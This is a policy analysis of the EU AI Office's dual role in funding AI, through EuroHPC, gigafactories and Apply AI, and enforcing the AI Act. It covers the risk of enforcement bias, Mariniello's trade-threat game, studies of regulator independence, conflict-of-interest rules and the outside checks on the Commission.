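In the table, "existing programmes" mainly means Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The split between policy and payment for Apply AI and GenAI4EU is inferred from how those programmes work.

| Programme | Legal basis and stage | EU money | National and private money | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Continent Action Plan | Communication, April 2025; under way | None of its own | None of its own | AI Office coordinates |
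| AI factories | EuroHPC regulation, amended 2024; 19 sites selected | Part of EuroHPC's €4.12 billion ceiling | Part of a €10 billion target that includes the EU share | EuroHPC |
| AI gigafactories | EuroHPC regulation, amended January 2026; call opened in July | €1 billion committed, €4 billion envisaged | States at least match the EU; €20 billion hoped for from investors | EuroHPC for the public side, private consortia for the sites |
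| Apply AI | Communication, October 2025; calls under way | Up to €1 billion from existing programmes | No separate figure | AI Office for policy; programme managers pay |
| GenAI4EU | Communication, January 2024; under way | From existing programmes | No separate figure | AI Office for policy; programme managers pay |
| Horizon Europe, AI parts | Regulation (EU) 2021/695; runs to 2027 | No AI budget line | Varies by project | Mainly HaDEA for digital research |
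| Digital Europe, AI parts | Regulation (EU) 2021/694; runs to 2027 | Part of €1.3 billion for 2025–2027 | Varies by project | DG CONNECT's unit R.5 and HaDEA |

The programmes closest to the enforcers are the ones without budgets of their own. EuroHPC, which has the most expensive projects, is a separate EU body with its own governing board and accounts. An engineer in AI Safety has no obvious part in deciding who gets time on a supercomputer, but Sioli is responsible for both that engineer's work and the strategy the supercomputers serve.

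### Where the two lines meet

The enforcement and investment lines first meet in Sioli's directorate, and the two kinds of work are mixed beyond the organisation chart too. The European Commission's page about the Office lists the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changes the enforcers' own powers, under "Initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI", between Apply AI and GenAI4EU.

One level higher, Viola is responsible for both funding and enforcement, as well as for unit R.5 and the directorate that oversees EuroHPC. HaDEA and EuroHPC are legally separate, but DG CONNECT supervises the digital part of HaDEA's work, and the Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board.

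Virkkunen also has both tasks. In a progress report for the first seven months of 2025, published by the European Commission, she lists "boosting Artificial Intelligence application and innovation" and the "timely and predictable implementation" of the EU's digital rules among her priorities. She also lists a consultation that combines the two, on the Apply AI Strategy and ways to support a competitive AI industry, "including by ensuring the proper application of the Artificial Intelligence Act".

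All three people who could settle a dispute between AI Safety and the Office's innovation units also have investment plans to deliver. This arrangement is not unusual, because every commissioner with a large portfolio has to balance several aims. Virkkunen also calls implementing the digital rulebook a "top priority" in the report.

### Targets for investment and enforcement

The European Commission's *Management plan 2026* (2026) for DG CONNECT, dated 19 March, covers both enforcement and investment, but the best-known investment targets come from political announcements and calls for bids. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports on an internal Commission document with enforcement priorities for the year. The table compares investment and enforcement, and includes the 2027 recruitment target from the Office's own job notice, but its rows do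 not correspond to each other.

| Investment targets | Enforcement priorities and targets |
| --- | --- |
| Up to seven gigafactories, with operation by mid-2028 | Procedural rules for general-purpose AI |
| About €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private money for them | The AI Office's market surveillance role |
| At least €1 billion a year for AI from EU programmes | Regulatory sandboxes |
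| €200 billion in AI investment through InvestAI | About 40 contract staff for enforcement in 2027 |

The left-hand column lists numbers that a journalist can check in two years. The right-hand column lists mostly preparatory work, and none of the enforcement items sets a number of models to evaluate or cases to finish. A quota for fines could push officials to punish companies that had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to avoid one. A target for the number of models tested each year would carry much less of that risk.

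According to Bertuzzi, the Commission also gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. Limited staff time explains this choice at least as well as leniency towards industry does. The Act already contains criteria the Commission can use, but the Office could hardly have run a case without procedural rules, which the Commission adopted later in 2026.

In 2024, the Commission told the Court of Auditors that AI-specific performance targets were unnecessary because its existing indicators were enough. The Council backed the Commission that November, according to Warso and Keseru. So the EU's budget reporting has no set of AI indicators to match the very large sums that political leaders have announced for AI.

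### Companies on both sides

Only a few companies whose models the AI Office supervises are known to receive EU support, and they are mainly European developers. The Office supervises the more than 30 providers that received the Commission's first information requests, and possibly others.

Mistral AI, the French developer, is the most prominent case. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked EuroHPC and the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Bologna, for computing resources, but did not say how much computing time it had used. The model was small, and neither the AI Office nor the AI Act existed yet. Mistral's later, larger models are much more likely to interest the AI Safety unit, but this early help is weak evidence that Mistral still depends on EU computing.

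More recent cases involve smaller companies. In June 2024, four winners of the EU-funded Large AI Grand Challenge shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time on Leonardo and on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. They were Lingua Custodia of France, Multiverse Computing of Spain, Textgain of Belgium and Tilde of Latvia. Tilde used its share to train TildeOpen, a language model with 30 billion parameters. The training probably took several times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but far fewer than the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Multiverse mostly compresses models trained by other companies, so it may not count as the provider of all the models it sells.

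The German developer Aleph Alpha joined OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for European languages. The project started in February 2025 with €20.6 million from Digital Europe, shared among about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Aleph Alpha and Mistral have both signed the code of practice for general-purpose models.

A complete list would take considerable work. Warso and Keseru found that grants the Commission manages directly are fairly easy to trace by recipient, but that public records for other kinds of support have gaps. The European Innovation Council's fund needs a company's consent before it publishes an equity investment. The European Investment Fund names the companies that receive support through its InvestEU equity funds, but not the amounts. A model developer could therefore receive public money without the amount appearing in any central database.

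The gigafactories could increase the overlap. Multiverse belonged to a Spanish group, along with Telefónica, the construction company ACS and others, that was preparing a bid. Multiverse may still end up with nothing.

The tender also allows much larger model providers to take part as customers. Open Future explains that the specifications let "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, be anchor customers, whose early orders help make a site viable. The think tank cites a Commission impact assessment showing that data centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly because these contracts bring a faster return. All three also provide general-purpose AI models. They would pay for capacity rather than receive EU grants, but a gigafactory could come to depend on their orders. Bidders that initially rely on a few large customers must show how,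 and by when, they will attract more European users.

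## How could promoting AI distort the enforcement of AI rules?

A department that needs European AI to succeed might go easy on the companies that build it, or treat their foreign rivals more harshly than the facts justify. Either would be enforcement bias, which means enforcing rules more weakly or more harshly than the law and facts warrant because the enforcer also has another goal. This bias is a risk, but so far it has not been shown. In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a March 2026 brief for the think tank Bruegel, the economist Mario Mariniello saw no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced its main digital laws. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models at that point.

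Critics often treat three different pressures on the Commission as one: DG CONNECT's own interest in European AI, the Commission's dealings with other powers, and member states' wish to protect their companies. A measure that reduces one of these pressures may not reduce the others.

### Three pressures and two remedies

Of the pressures that could distort enforcement, only DG CONNECT's own interest in promoting AI comes from the AI Office's place in the Commission. DG CONNECT officials coordinate the EU's AI investment plans and have to show results.

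Trade and security pressure affects the whole Commission, which negotiates with the United States, where most of the largest model developers are based. Zenner and Koomen argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that this turns enforcement into something the EU can trade away. They report that in 2025, after US tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. It ruled against both companies that April. In early 2026, von der Leyen reportedly ordered the Commission's competition department to delay a fine it had already prepared against Google's search business. Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament, and he and Koomen campaign for a new enforcer, including in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026).

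Member states can also pressure the Commission, because it needs their votes for its laws and its budget. Zenner and Koomen think this gives the Commission a reason to spare "national champions", but they give no example involving AI. The closest example comes from lawmaking. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing such models at the time.

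One advantage of the present arrangement is that a government cannot shield a model developer through its own regulator, because only the Commission enforces these rules. Distrust of Ireland as a regulator of the large platforms helped persuade lawmakers to centralise enforcement of the Digital Services Act too, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (2022), by Ilaria Buri.

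The table compares two remedies: moving the AI Office to another directorate-general, and giving its enforcement work to a separate agency.

| Pressure | Another directorate-general | A separate agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DG CONNECT's interest in European AI | Removes most of it, unless the new department has the same commissioner or its own AI programmes | Removes it, if the agency has its own budget and no promotional tasks |
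| The Commission's trade and security dealings | Leaves it, because the College still decides | Removes most of it, if the agency takes the final decision |
| Member states shielding their firms | Leaves it, for the same reason | Reduces it, depending on who runs the agency |

The Google case is the best evidence for the middle row. The competition department does not run the EU's AI investment programmes, but its fine was still held up at a higher level.

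The make-up of an agency's board would determine how far it keeps governments out of its decisions. Bruegel describes two models. The heads of national regulators decide on fines at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), while a chair and five independent full-time members decide on them at AMLA, the new anti-money-laundering authority. An AI agency on the ESMA model would give national officials a vote on fines, which they do not have now.

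In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, De Streel and Meyers (2025) propose the lighter remedy of separate teams inside the Commission for enforcement and industrial strategy. This change would address the first row of the table and little else. They also suggest splitting the Commission itself into a regulatory authority and a geopolitical executive. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among their project's supporters.

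### How DG CONNECT's interest could affect a case

**Shared superiors.** If the AI Safety unit wants to evaluate a European developer's newest model, its proposal goes to Sioli and Viola, who also have AI investment plans to deliver. Enforcement could weaken without either of them blocking the proposal. They might ask for another month of technical dialogue, perhaps for good reasons, and after two or three such requests the head of unit may propose fewer evaluations of European models.

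Buri argued in 2022 that the Commission's other policies would probably influence its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. One of her examples is the transfer of personal data to the United States, for which the Commission had to weigh trade against privacy. It twice approved a transfer scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down both approvals, in 2015 and 2020, because they did not protect Europeans' rights adequately. These cases show the Commission reaching unlawful decisions while pursuing two aims, although neither case involved the Commission punishing anyone.

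Model tests and grants share a budget, so a test that costs €3 million more than planned may have to compete with support for small firms. Hardly anyone outside the Office will notice if a test is cancelled, but firms will notice if they lose a grant. However, the Office's recruitment plans favour enforcement.

**Measures of success.** By mid-2028 Virkkunen should be able to open a gigafactory, but she will have nothing comparable to show for an accident that enforcement prevented. A Verfassungsblog post (2025) noted that people judge the Commission, as a political actor, by its political successes, and described this as a danger for enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The same problem could affect AI Safety. When an engineer spends six months testing a model and finds it sound, the work is useful, but nobody will announce it.

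**Partners under supervision.** If Multiverse Computing, from the Spanish gigafactory group, turned out to have broken the rules for model providers, a formal case during the tender could embarrass the bidders and the Commission. Even officials acting in good faith may find a company's explanation more believable after working with its staff on a code of practice for two years.

Any of these influences could lead an official not to propose a case, which is the hardest outcome to prove. As Bruegel points out, only the parties have the information needed to tell whether the Commission should have acted.

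Its example concerns X and the Digital Services Act. In August 2025 X gave the Commission a risk assessment of its platform that did not mention that people might use Grok, the company's AI model, to make sexualised deepfakes of minors. In January 2026 sexualised images flooded the platform. An outsider cannot tell whether officials overlooked the gap, had no time to pursue it or worried about how the US government would react. X is American, so favouritism towards European AI is an unlikely explanation, but if officials neglected a case about a European model, outsiders would find it just as hard to tell why.

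### Why the bias could run both ways

DG CONNECT promotes both the use of AI in Europe and the European companies that develop it. Both aims are reasons for leniency when a case concerns a European model. They conflict when it concerns an American model, because strict enforcement could reduce the use of AI in Europe but help European competitors.

Promoting AI could give the Commission reasons to be lenient with American companies. Withdrawing a popular American model would disrupt thousands of businesses that the Apply AI Strategy had encouraged to use AI, and a gigafactory might depend on orders from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But the same withdrawal could bring Mistral new customers, which is a reason to be harsh. So even if promotion does influence enforcement, it would not necessarily lead the Commission to favour European firms over American ones, as is commonly assumed.

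In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), Mariniello warned that the Commission might penalise foreign competitors in the false belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. It could also move staff from cases about European mergers and subsidies to cases about big tech. In the 2026 brief, he found that the words "protect European" appeared in Commission publications on digital and related policies about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This is weak evidence of protectionism, because the count would also include a press release about protecting European children.

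The AI Act leaves room for uneven treatment. Suppose a French model and a Californian one both fall slightly below the computing threshold for systemic risk and do equally badly in safety tests. If the Commission puts only the Californian model into the stricter class, only its provider bears the cost of the extra duties.

The Californian company could at least challenge the decision in court. When the Commission is too lenient, the company concerned has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know about the problem. Excessive harshness is therefore easier to correct than excessive leniency.

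### A trade threat as a game

Mariniello uses game theory to explain how an independent enforcer could resist American pressure. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against a US company, and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. If the EU enforces, it gains *B* and the United States loses *L*. A tariff starts a trade war, in which the EU loses *D*<sub>EU</sub> and the United States loses *D*<sub>US</sub>. Mariniello assumes that *B* > *L* > 0 and that the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement (*D*<sub>EU</sub> > *B*).

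The brief uses only symbols, but numbers make the game easier to follow. Suppose *B* is 4, *L* is 2, and a trade war would bring a loss of 6 for the EU and 5 for the US. Each cell lists the EU's result first.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU enforces | −2, −7 | 4, −2 |
| EU does not enforce | −6, −5 | 0, 0 |

Without a credible threat, the EU enforces, because enforcing gives it a payoff of −2 instead of −6 if there is a tariff, and 4 instead of 0 if there is none. The United States does better without a tariff whether or not the EU enforces. The result is enforcement and no tariff, and neither side can do better by changing course alone.

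Now suppose Washington commits itself to imposing a tariff whenever the EU enforces, and only then. The case is worth 4 to the EU, but the trade war would subtract 6, so enforcing leaves it with −2. Holding back leaves it with 0, so a Commission that is free to choose will hold back.

An enforcer that must apply the law, and that the Commission cannot stop, removes the bottom row of the table. The United States then gets −7 with a tariff and −2 without one, so a tariff lowers its payoff by 5 without gaining any leniency. In this strategy, which Mariniello (2025) calls "burning the bridge", the Commission gives up the power to retreat so that threatening it becomes pointless.

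But both sides might be committed. If Washington imposes the tariff anyway, the EU gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by yielding. Mariniello expects the United States to give up eventually, because each round of retaliation hurts it without gaining it anything.

The EU does not need to be certain of this. If *p* is the probability that the tariff comes regardless, a bound enforcer gives the EU an average of 4 − 6*p*, which is better than yielding as long as *p* is below two thirds. If a trade war cost the EU 20 instead of 6, *p* would have to be below one fifth. The case for binding the Commission therefore weakens as the threatened losses grow.

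The brief cites a British case from January 2026, when the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the independent communications regulator. Mariniello considers the threat empty because the British government has no control over Ofcom's investigations. Even so, an independent EU enforcer should expect to receive similar threats.

### Testing the game's assumptions

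The assumption that *B* is larger than *L* matters only for the claim that enforcement creates more value than it destroys. It doesn't affect what either side does, so every choice in the example would stay the same if *L* were 10.

The assumption that tariffs hurt the United States matters much more. If an American president liked tariffs for their own sake, and gained 1 from them instead of losing 5, the United States would impose the tariff whatever the EU did. The EU should then enforce its rules, because it would get −2 by enforcing them and −6 by not doing so, and it would not need an independent agency to enforce them. Mariniello notes that a US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 limited the president's power to impose tariffs without Congress. The US government can still retaliate against foreign measures it considers discriminatory.

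The weakest assumption is that the EU can bind itself. An agency has to apply the law, but Washington can press the Commission, Parliament and the member states to change that law or cut the agency's budget. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force.

More importantly for the AI Office, the game models trade threats, not promotion. When DG CONNECT spares a European developer because it wants European AI to succeed, no opponent is threatening it, so removing its discretion over enforcement would not change an opponent's behaviour.

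The same kind of numbers can illustrate the effect of promotion. Suppose a justified case against a European company would benefit the public by 4 but harm the department by 5, through embarrassment and delays to its programmes. The total is −1, so the department drops the case. Now suppose a weak case against a foreign rival would harm the public by 1 but benefit the department by 3, because it helps European firms. The total is 2, so the department goes ahead. Without its interest in promotion, the department would pursue the first case and drop the second.

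A directorate-general without AI programmes could achieve that as well as an agency could. In the trade game, moving the Office within the Commission would achieve nothing, because the College could still hold back enforcement. Mariniello's game therefore supports an agency as protection against pressure from Washington, but it gives no reason to prefer an agency as a way to end DG CONNECT's double role. The brief does not recommend an agency for the AI Act at present.

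### What studies of other regulators found

Mariniello also cites research on whether political influence weakens enforcement and whether independence improves it. These studies support his argument less directly than the brief suggests.

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) compared US commercial and savings banks that lobbied with those that did not. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against the banks that lobbied. For a bank with a 10% chance of facing enforcement action, lobbying would reduce that chance to about 5.5%. Each additional year of lobbying experience lowered the probability by 11.4%, according to Lambert's summary of the paper for the Cato Institute.

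Banks that lobby may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement. Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2015), an earlier version with data for 1999 to 2012, addresses this by using two factors that should affect lobbying but not, by themselves, later enforcement: the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and its initial number of offices. The number of offices is less convincing because a bank's size could influence regulators directly, although Lambert controlled for size and repeated the analysis without the large banks.

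Lobbying could also reduce enforcement innocently, if lobbyists give regulators accurate information that makes action unnecessary. The lobbying banks should then have been relatively healthy, but their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets almost 50% lower. These results fit favouritism better, though Lambert could not exclude the other explanation.

The study is relevant to Brussels, where the digital industry's spending on lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Zenner and Koomen. But it measures companies' influence on regulators, not a regulator's own interest in an industry. It also lends little support to the case for an independent agency, because the effect appeared at two regulators that are independent agencies, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The effect was strongest at the third regulator,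 a bureau of the US Treasury, but that bureau supervises a different set of banks.

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 yearly observations. They measured formal independence using legal provisions such as the length of the head's term and the grounds for dismissal. They measured quality using star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

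An authority with average characteristics had a 20% chance of receiving at least four stars. Moving its independence into the top fifth raised that chance to just over 40%, a larger effect than adding 100 staff. Formal duties to report to politicians did not improve the ratings and may have lowered them. One exception to the general pattern was Germany's cartel office, whose rating rose from four stars to five despite its low score for formal independence.

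This is probably the best evidence that independence helps enforcers, but Koop and Hanretty left out authorities inside ministries, such as the antitrust division of the US Justice Department. They would have left out the AI Office for the same reason. Their result suggests that more independent agencies do better work than less independent ones, but it does not show that agencies do better than government departments.

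In *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, Guidi (2015) studied competition enforcement in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009. He scored independence on a scale from 0 to 1, counting countries without an independent authority as zero. He reasoned that if independence made enforcement more credible, it should raise foreign investment and lower consumer prices, but he found no significant effect on either.

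Those measure a competition authority's work only indirectly. Wars, wages and oil prices all affect consumer prices, so they could easily mask the effect of better enforcement. Guidi made a similar point himself.

Bruegel overstates Guidi's findings by citing them as confirmation that independence has no effect if it exists only on paper and governments keep some control. Guidi measured only formal independence, and suggested that real independence might matter more to investors. Another study in the brief, by Ma in 2010, found that real independence improved enforcement while formal independence did not. Formal and real independence often go together, at least in established democracies, according to research that Koop and Hanretty cite, including their own *Shall the law set them free* (2012).

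An earlier working paper, Guidi's *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance*, is more relevant to cases that never open. Guidi found that competition authorities with more formal independence investigated more cases and issued more decisions. A higher caseload doesn't necessarily mean better enforcement, but the finding is consistent with the worry that political control leads to inaction.

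None of this work tests what happens when the enforcer also promotes the industry. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* (2017) comes closer by examining regulators with competing missions, including the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the Japanese nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima disaster. The Japanese regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which makes it an obvious parallel to the AI Office. Many commentators blamed such arrangements for the disasters, but Carrigan disputes that competing missions alone explain the failures. The parallel is therefore a reason for concern but not proof that the AI Office will fail the same way.

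### The case for keeping promotion and enforcement together

Supporters of keeping promotion and enforcement in the same department say that officials who promote AI know things that enforcers need to know. Officials who help a consortium train a language model learn what computing time costs, which records a developer keeps and how long a safety test should take, so a company would find it harder to mislead them. They may also hear about a new technique from a start-up months before it appears in a formal document.

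Officials who have tried to apply a badly written article in a real case are also well placed to rewrite it. The AI Office helps draft the Commission's AI legislation, and Mariniello expects the quality of those drafts to fall significantly if the Commission loses the Office's experts.

Defenders of the US Federal Reserve made a similar argument after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics wanted to take bank supervision away from it. As Carrigan recounts, the defenders said that supervision gave the Fed data for setting monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend to troubled banks. Opponents answered that several large banks had failed despite its supervision.

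Zenner and Koomen are also sceptical of the Commission. They write that the AI Office has struggled to coordinate with the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act teams on shared problems such as deepfakes, even though they are all part of the same organisation.

A promoter of European AI has good reason to want it to be safe, since a hospital that has had one bad experience with an AI product may not buy another. In this view, strict enforcement is part of promotion, as the "twin objective" in the Office's founding Decision implies. But this argument works best over about ten years, because trust takes time to bring benefits, and a commissioner serves for only five. Someone who worries about public trust may also prefer to have a secret flaw fixed quietly, which protects users of that model but leaves other developers unaware of the danger.

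The Office's structure also weakens the argument that working beside the staff who promote AI gives enforcers expertise. The engineers in AI Safety share managers with those staff, and bias could reach a case through the managers. Yet the engineers have little of the daily contact meant to justify the arrangement, because other bodies run most of the projects. The Commission could arrange that contact without shared managers, for example by lending supercomputing experts to AI Safety for a few months at a time.

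## What inside the Commission keeps enforcement apart from promotion?

The AI Office's enforcement units are separate from the units that fund and promote AI, and EU staff rules keep officials away from cases in which they have a personal interest. Little else separates the two kinds of work. Neither the Office's founding Decision nor the European Commission's web page about the Office mentions a barrier between the units. The Commission does not appear to have published any internal protocol on what the units may tell each other or who decides when their aims conflict.

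The closest thing to a barrier is a rule the European Parliament and Council adopted in the Digital Omnibus, which lets the Office use the information it collects about chatbots and platforms only for the purposes of the AI Act. Officials who passed a company's test results to colleagues assessing its grant application would probably break this rule, though they could argue that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated purposes. The rule also doesn't stop an official who promotes AI from giving an opinion on an enforcement case.

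### Rules about personal interests

The Staff Regulations require all EU officials to be impartial and not to take instructions from anyone outside their institution. Officials must report any family or financial interest in a matter and may not handle that matter. They need permission for outside work. For two years after leaving, they must report new jobs, and the institution can forbid a job that is related to their recent work and conflicts with the institution's interests. These rules would cover a lawyer in Regulation and Compliance who owned shares in Mistral, or an engineer who tested a company's models and then went to work for it.

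The staff rules do not cover a conflict between two official duties. Sioli can follow all of them and still have to choose between enforcing the AI Act and promoting AI.

An official who thinks an order is irregular can object in writing, and the superior must then reply in writing. If the next person up the hierarchy confirms the order, the official must carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An order to postpone a model test by a month would rarely be manifestly illegal, but the exchange would at least leave a record.

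Under similar rules in the EU's Financial Regulation, officials who award grants must stay out of decisions where family ties, political or national affinity, or economic interests could affect their judgement. A committee normally scores applications against published criteria. The regulation also links enforcement to funding, because the EU can exclude a company from grants for grave professional misconduct, which can include breaking the law intentionally or through gross negligence. DG CONNECT might therefore lose a partner in its funding programmes if a European developer is fined.

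The European Commission says DG CONNECT's managers publish minutes of all their meetings with interest representatives, so a journalist can check how often Sioli or Viola meets a particular developer. The commitment does not cover staff below head of unit, who probably do much of the talking in technical compliance dialogues.

### The dispute over the industrial AI envoy

A recent appointment outside AI Act enforcement shows how the conflict-of-interest rules work in practice. Von der Leyen's choice of Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's special envoy for industrial AI became public in May 2026. The Commission said Snabe would suspend several board roles, including one at Google Cloud, during his term, which runs until March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

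Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament raised concerns about von der Leyen's choice of AI envoy, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. Four campaign groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen on 10 June. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites the rule that each commissioner must ensure a special adviser has no conflict of interest. The commissioner who wants the adviser is therefore also responsible for checking for conflicts.

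The groups objected to Snabe's role at Siemens and his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). They had received no answer by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the lack of a reply. A later case, described in the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (12 November 2026), concerns the appointment itself. Snabe's term may well end before the Ombudsman reaches a conclusion.

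### Who has a duty to be independent

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. The Act places no equivalent duty on the Commission, and Zenner and Koomen note the same gap across the EU's digital laws. A member state that put its AI regulator under the official in charge of AI subsidies would have to explain how the regulator could stay impartial, but the Act does not require the Commission to do so.

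In December 2025, while discussing the Office's new powers over chatbots and platforms, member states asked whether it would be independent enough. The European Commission replied in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a slide presentation to Council officials. It said the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that checks products on sale, but would not be one, so the independence requirements for those authorities did not apply. The Commission added that it already enforced competition law and other digital laws. This explains why the law does not require the Office to be independent, but it does not answer the member states' question.

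The final text of the Omnibus weakens the Commission's argument. Recital 33 gives the Office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority" for the systems it supervises, and refers to the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which requires such authorities to be independent and impartial. A chatbot company could therefore argue that this duty now applies to the Office. The Commission could answer that recitals are not binding and that the articles transfer only powers. No such recital covers general-purpose models.

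The Commission could have given the better answer that the EU Treaties already require it to be independent. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government or other body. McGrath, then the Irish nominee for commissioner, promised Parliament in 2024 to respect this duty, as nominees usually do. However, the Treaties mainly protect the Commission from outsiders. Virkkunen may not drop a case on instructions from the French government, but the rule does not address the Commission dropping it because it wants a French developer to succeed.

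The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to impartial treatment by EU institutions. Two judgments suggest how the EU's Court of Justice might apply this right to the AI Office. In 2013 the Court rejected the removal company Ziegler's argument that the Commission could not fairly punish a cartel that had overcharged for moving the Commission's own officials. In 2019, however, it annulled a decision restricting a medicine made by August Wolff, because the lead assessor worked for a national authority that was in a legal dispute with the company over the same product. August Wolff had to show only a legitimate doubt about impartiality, not actual bias.

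An American developer could use the 2019 judgment to argue that officials who promote its European rivals should not supervise a case against it. The Commission would probably still win, because the courts have long accepted that it combines several tasks.

### What outsiders can check

Apart from the AI Act's own advisory bodies, the Commission faces five main outside checks. They differ most in whether they apply to matters on which the Office never opened a case.

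| Check | Who can start it | Possible result | A case that never opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to be heard | The company, after receiving preliminary findings | The Commission corrects an error before imposing a fine | Out of reach |
| EU courts | Mostly the company | The judges annul a decision or change a fine | Rarely within reach |
| European Ombudsman | Any EU citizen or resident, or the Ombudsman | A recommendation, which is not binding | Within reach |
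| European Court of Auditors | The auditors | A public report | Within reach as part of a pattern |
| Parliamentary questions | Any member of the European Parliament | A public answer | Within reach if the member knows what to ask |

The right to be heard mainly helps a company that the Commission is treating too harshly. The Commission's procedure for model providers, adopted in July 2026, allows written observations but no oral hearing. A company's outside lawyers can see most of the file, but not the Commission's internal documents. If an official in an innovation unit had emailed colleagues urging them to pursue an American rival, the lawyers could not demand the email.

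Those emails could matter in court. EU judges can annul a decision for "misuse of powers", using a power for a purpose other than the one the law intended. Punishing a company to help its competitors would qualify, but the company would need solid evidence of that motive. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission has imposed.

The Ombudsman can ask to inspect internal files and does not need a formal Commission decision to start an inquiry. In February 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up a complaint from a member of Parliament about the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires providers to document their models' energy consumption, but the code seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission had replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines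 assisting AI Act implementation* describes Anjinho's questions to the Commission, including how it would decide whether to approve the code through a binding act.

Five months later, the Omnibus removed the power to approve codes in this way, which made that question largely moot. It also required the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Such an inquiry can therefore expose a gap between the law and the Office's practice, but it cannot stop the Commission from proposing to change the law in the meantime.

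The Court of Auditors examines how the EU spends money and whether its policies work. It is unlikely to notice one missing case, but it can find a pattern of them. In a 2020 report on competition enforcement, it found that the Commission had limited capacity to monitor markets and detect infringements itself. A similar audit of the AI Office could compare how many evaluations engineers proposed with how many they carried out.

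Parliamentary questions are quicker. One prompted Virkkunen's reply about the size of the AI Safety unit, which Pisonero Hernández reported. But the department under scrutiny normally drafts the answer, and the Commission rarely discusses open investigations. Members could still ask for totals, such as how many models the Office has evaluated and how many of their providers are European.

### Why a dropped case is hard to challenge

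If the Commission fines a model developer, the developer has two months to challenge the fine in court. A software firm that complained about a developer's model is in a much weaker position if the Commission never opens a case.

The firm could try an action for failure to act. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and then wait two months. If the Commission replies with a clear position, even a refusal, the action generally fails. The firm must also show that the Commission owed it a decision, but a fine would be addressed to the developer, not to the firm.

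It could instead ask the court to annul the refusal. Complainants in competition cases sometimes do this, because they are entitled to a formal decision when the Commission rejects their complaint. The rules on AI models give complainants no such right, although a court might eventually recognise one for downstream providers. A hospital patient harmed by the model would have almost no chance of getting the refusal annulled.

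Member states and the European Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to act without showing that the case concerns them individually, but they must show that the Commission had a duty to act. In 2015 Sweden won such a case over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, because the Commission had missed a legal deadline of December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying them. A similar case over an AI model would be hard to win, because the Commission "may" investigate and fine a provider but does not have to.

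This discretion makes sense because if courts forced the Office to pursue every complaint, whoever complained most would set its priorities. Requiring the Office to explain its refusals would restrict it much less. The Omnibus already requires this when a national regulator asks the Office to act on a chatbot, and lawmakers could extend the rule to complaints about models.

### The promise of adequate resources

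The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 of the AI Act promising the Office "adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The paragraph doesn't specify a number of staff, a deadline, or which institution must provide the resources. Recital 29 names the Commission and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts the Commission advertised for 2027 are temporary.

Both texts do not change the EU's budget procedure, so the Commission can always answer that Parliament and the Council did not approve more money. The AI Office cannot sue. A member state or Parliament could try, but a judge would have to decide how many engineers are "adequate". Parliament's annual vote on the EU budget is a more practical way for it to enforce the promise.

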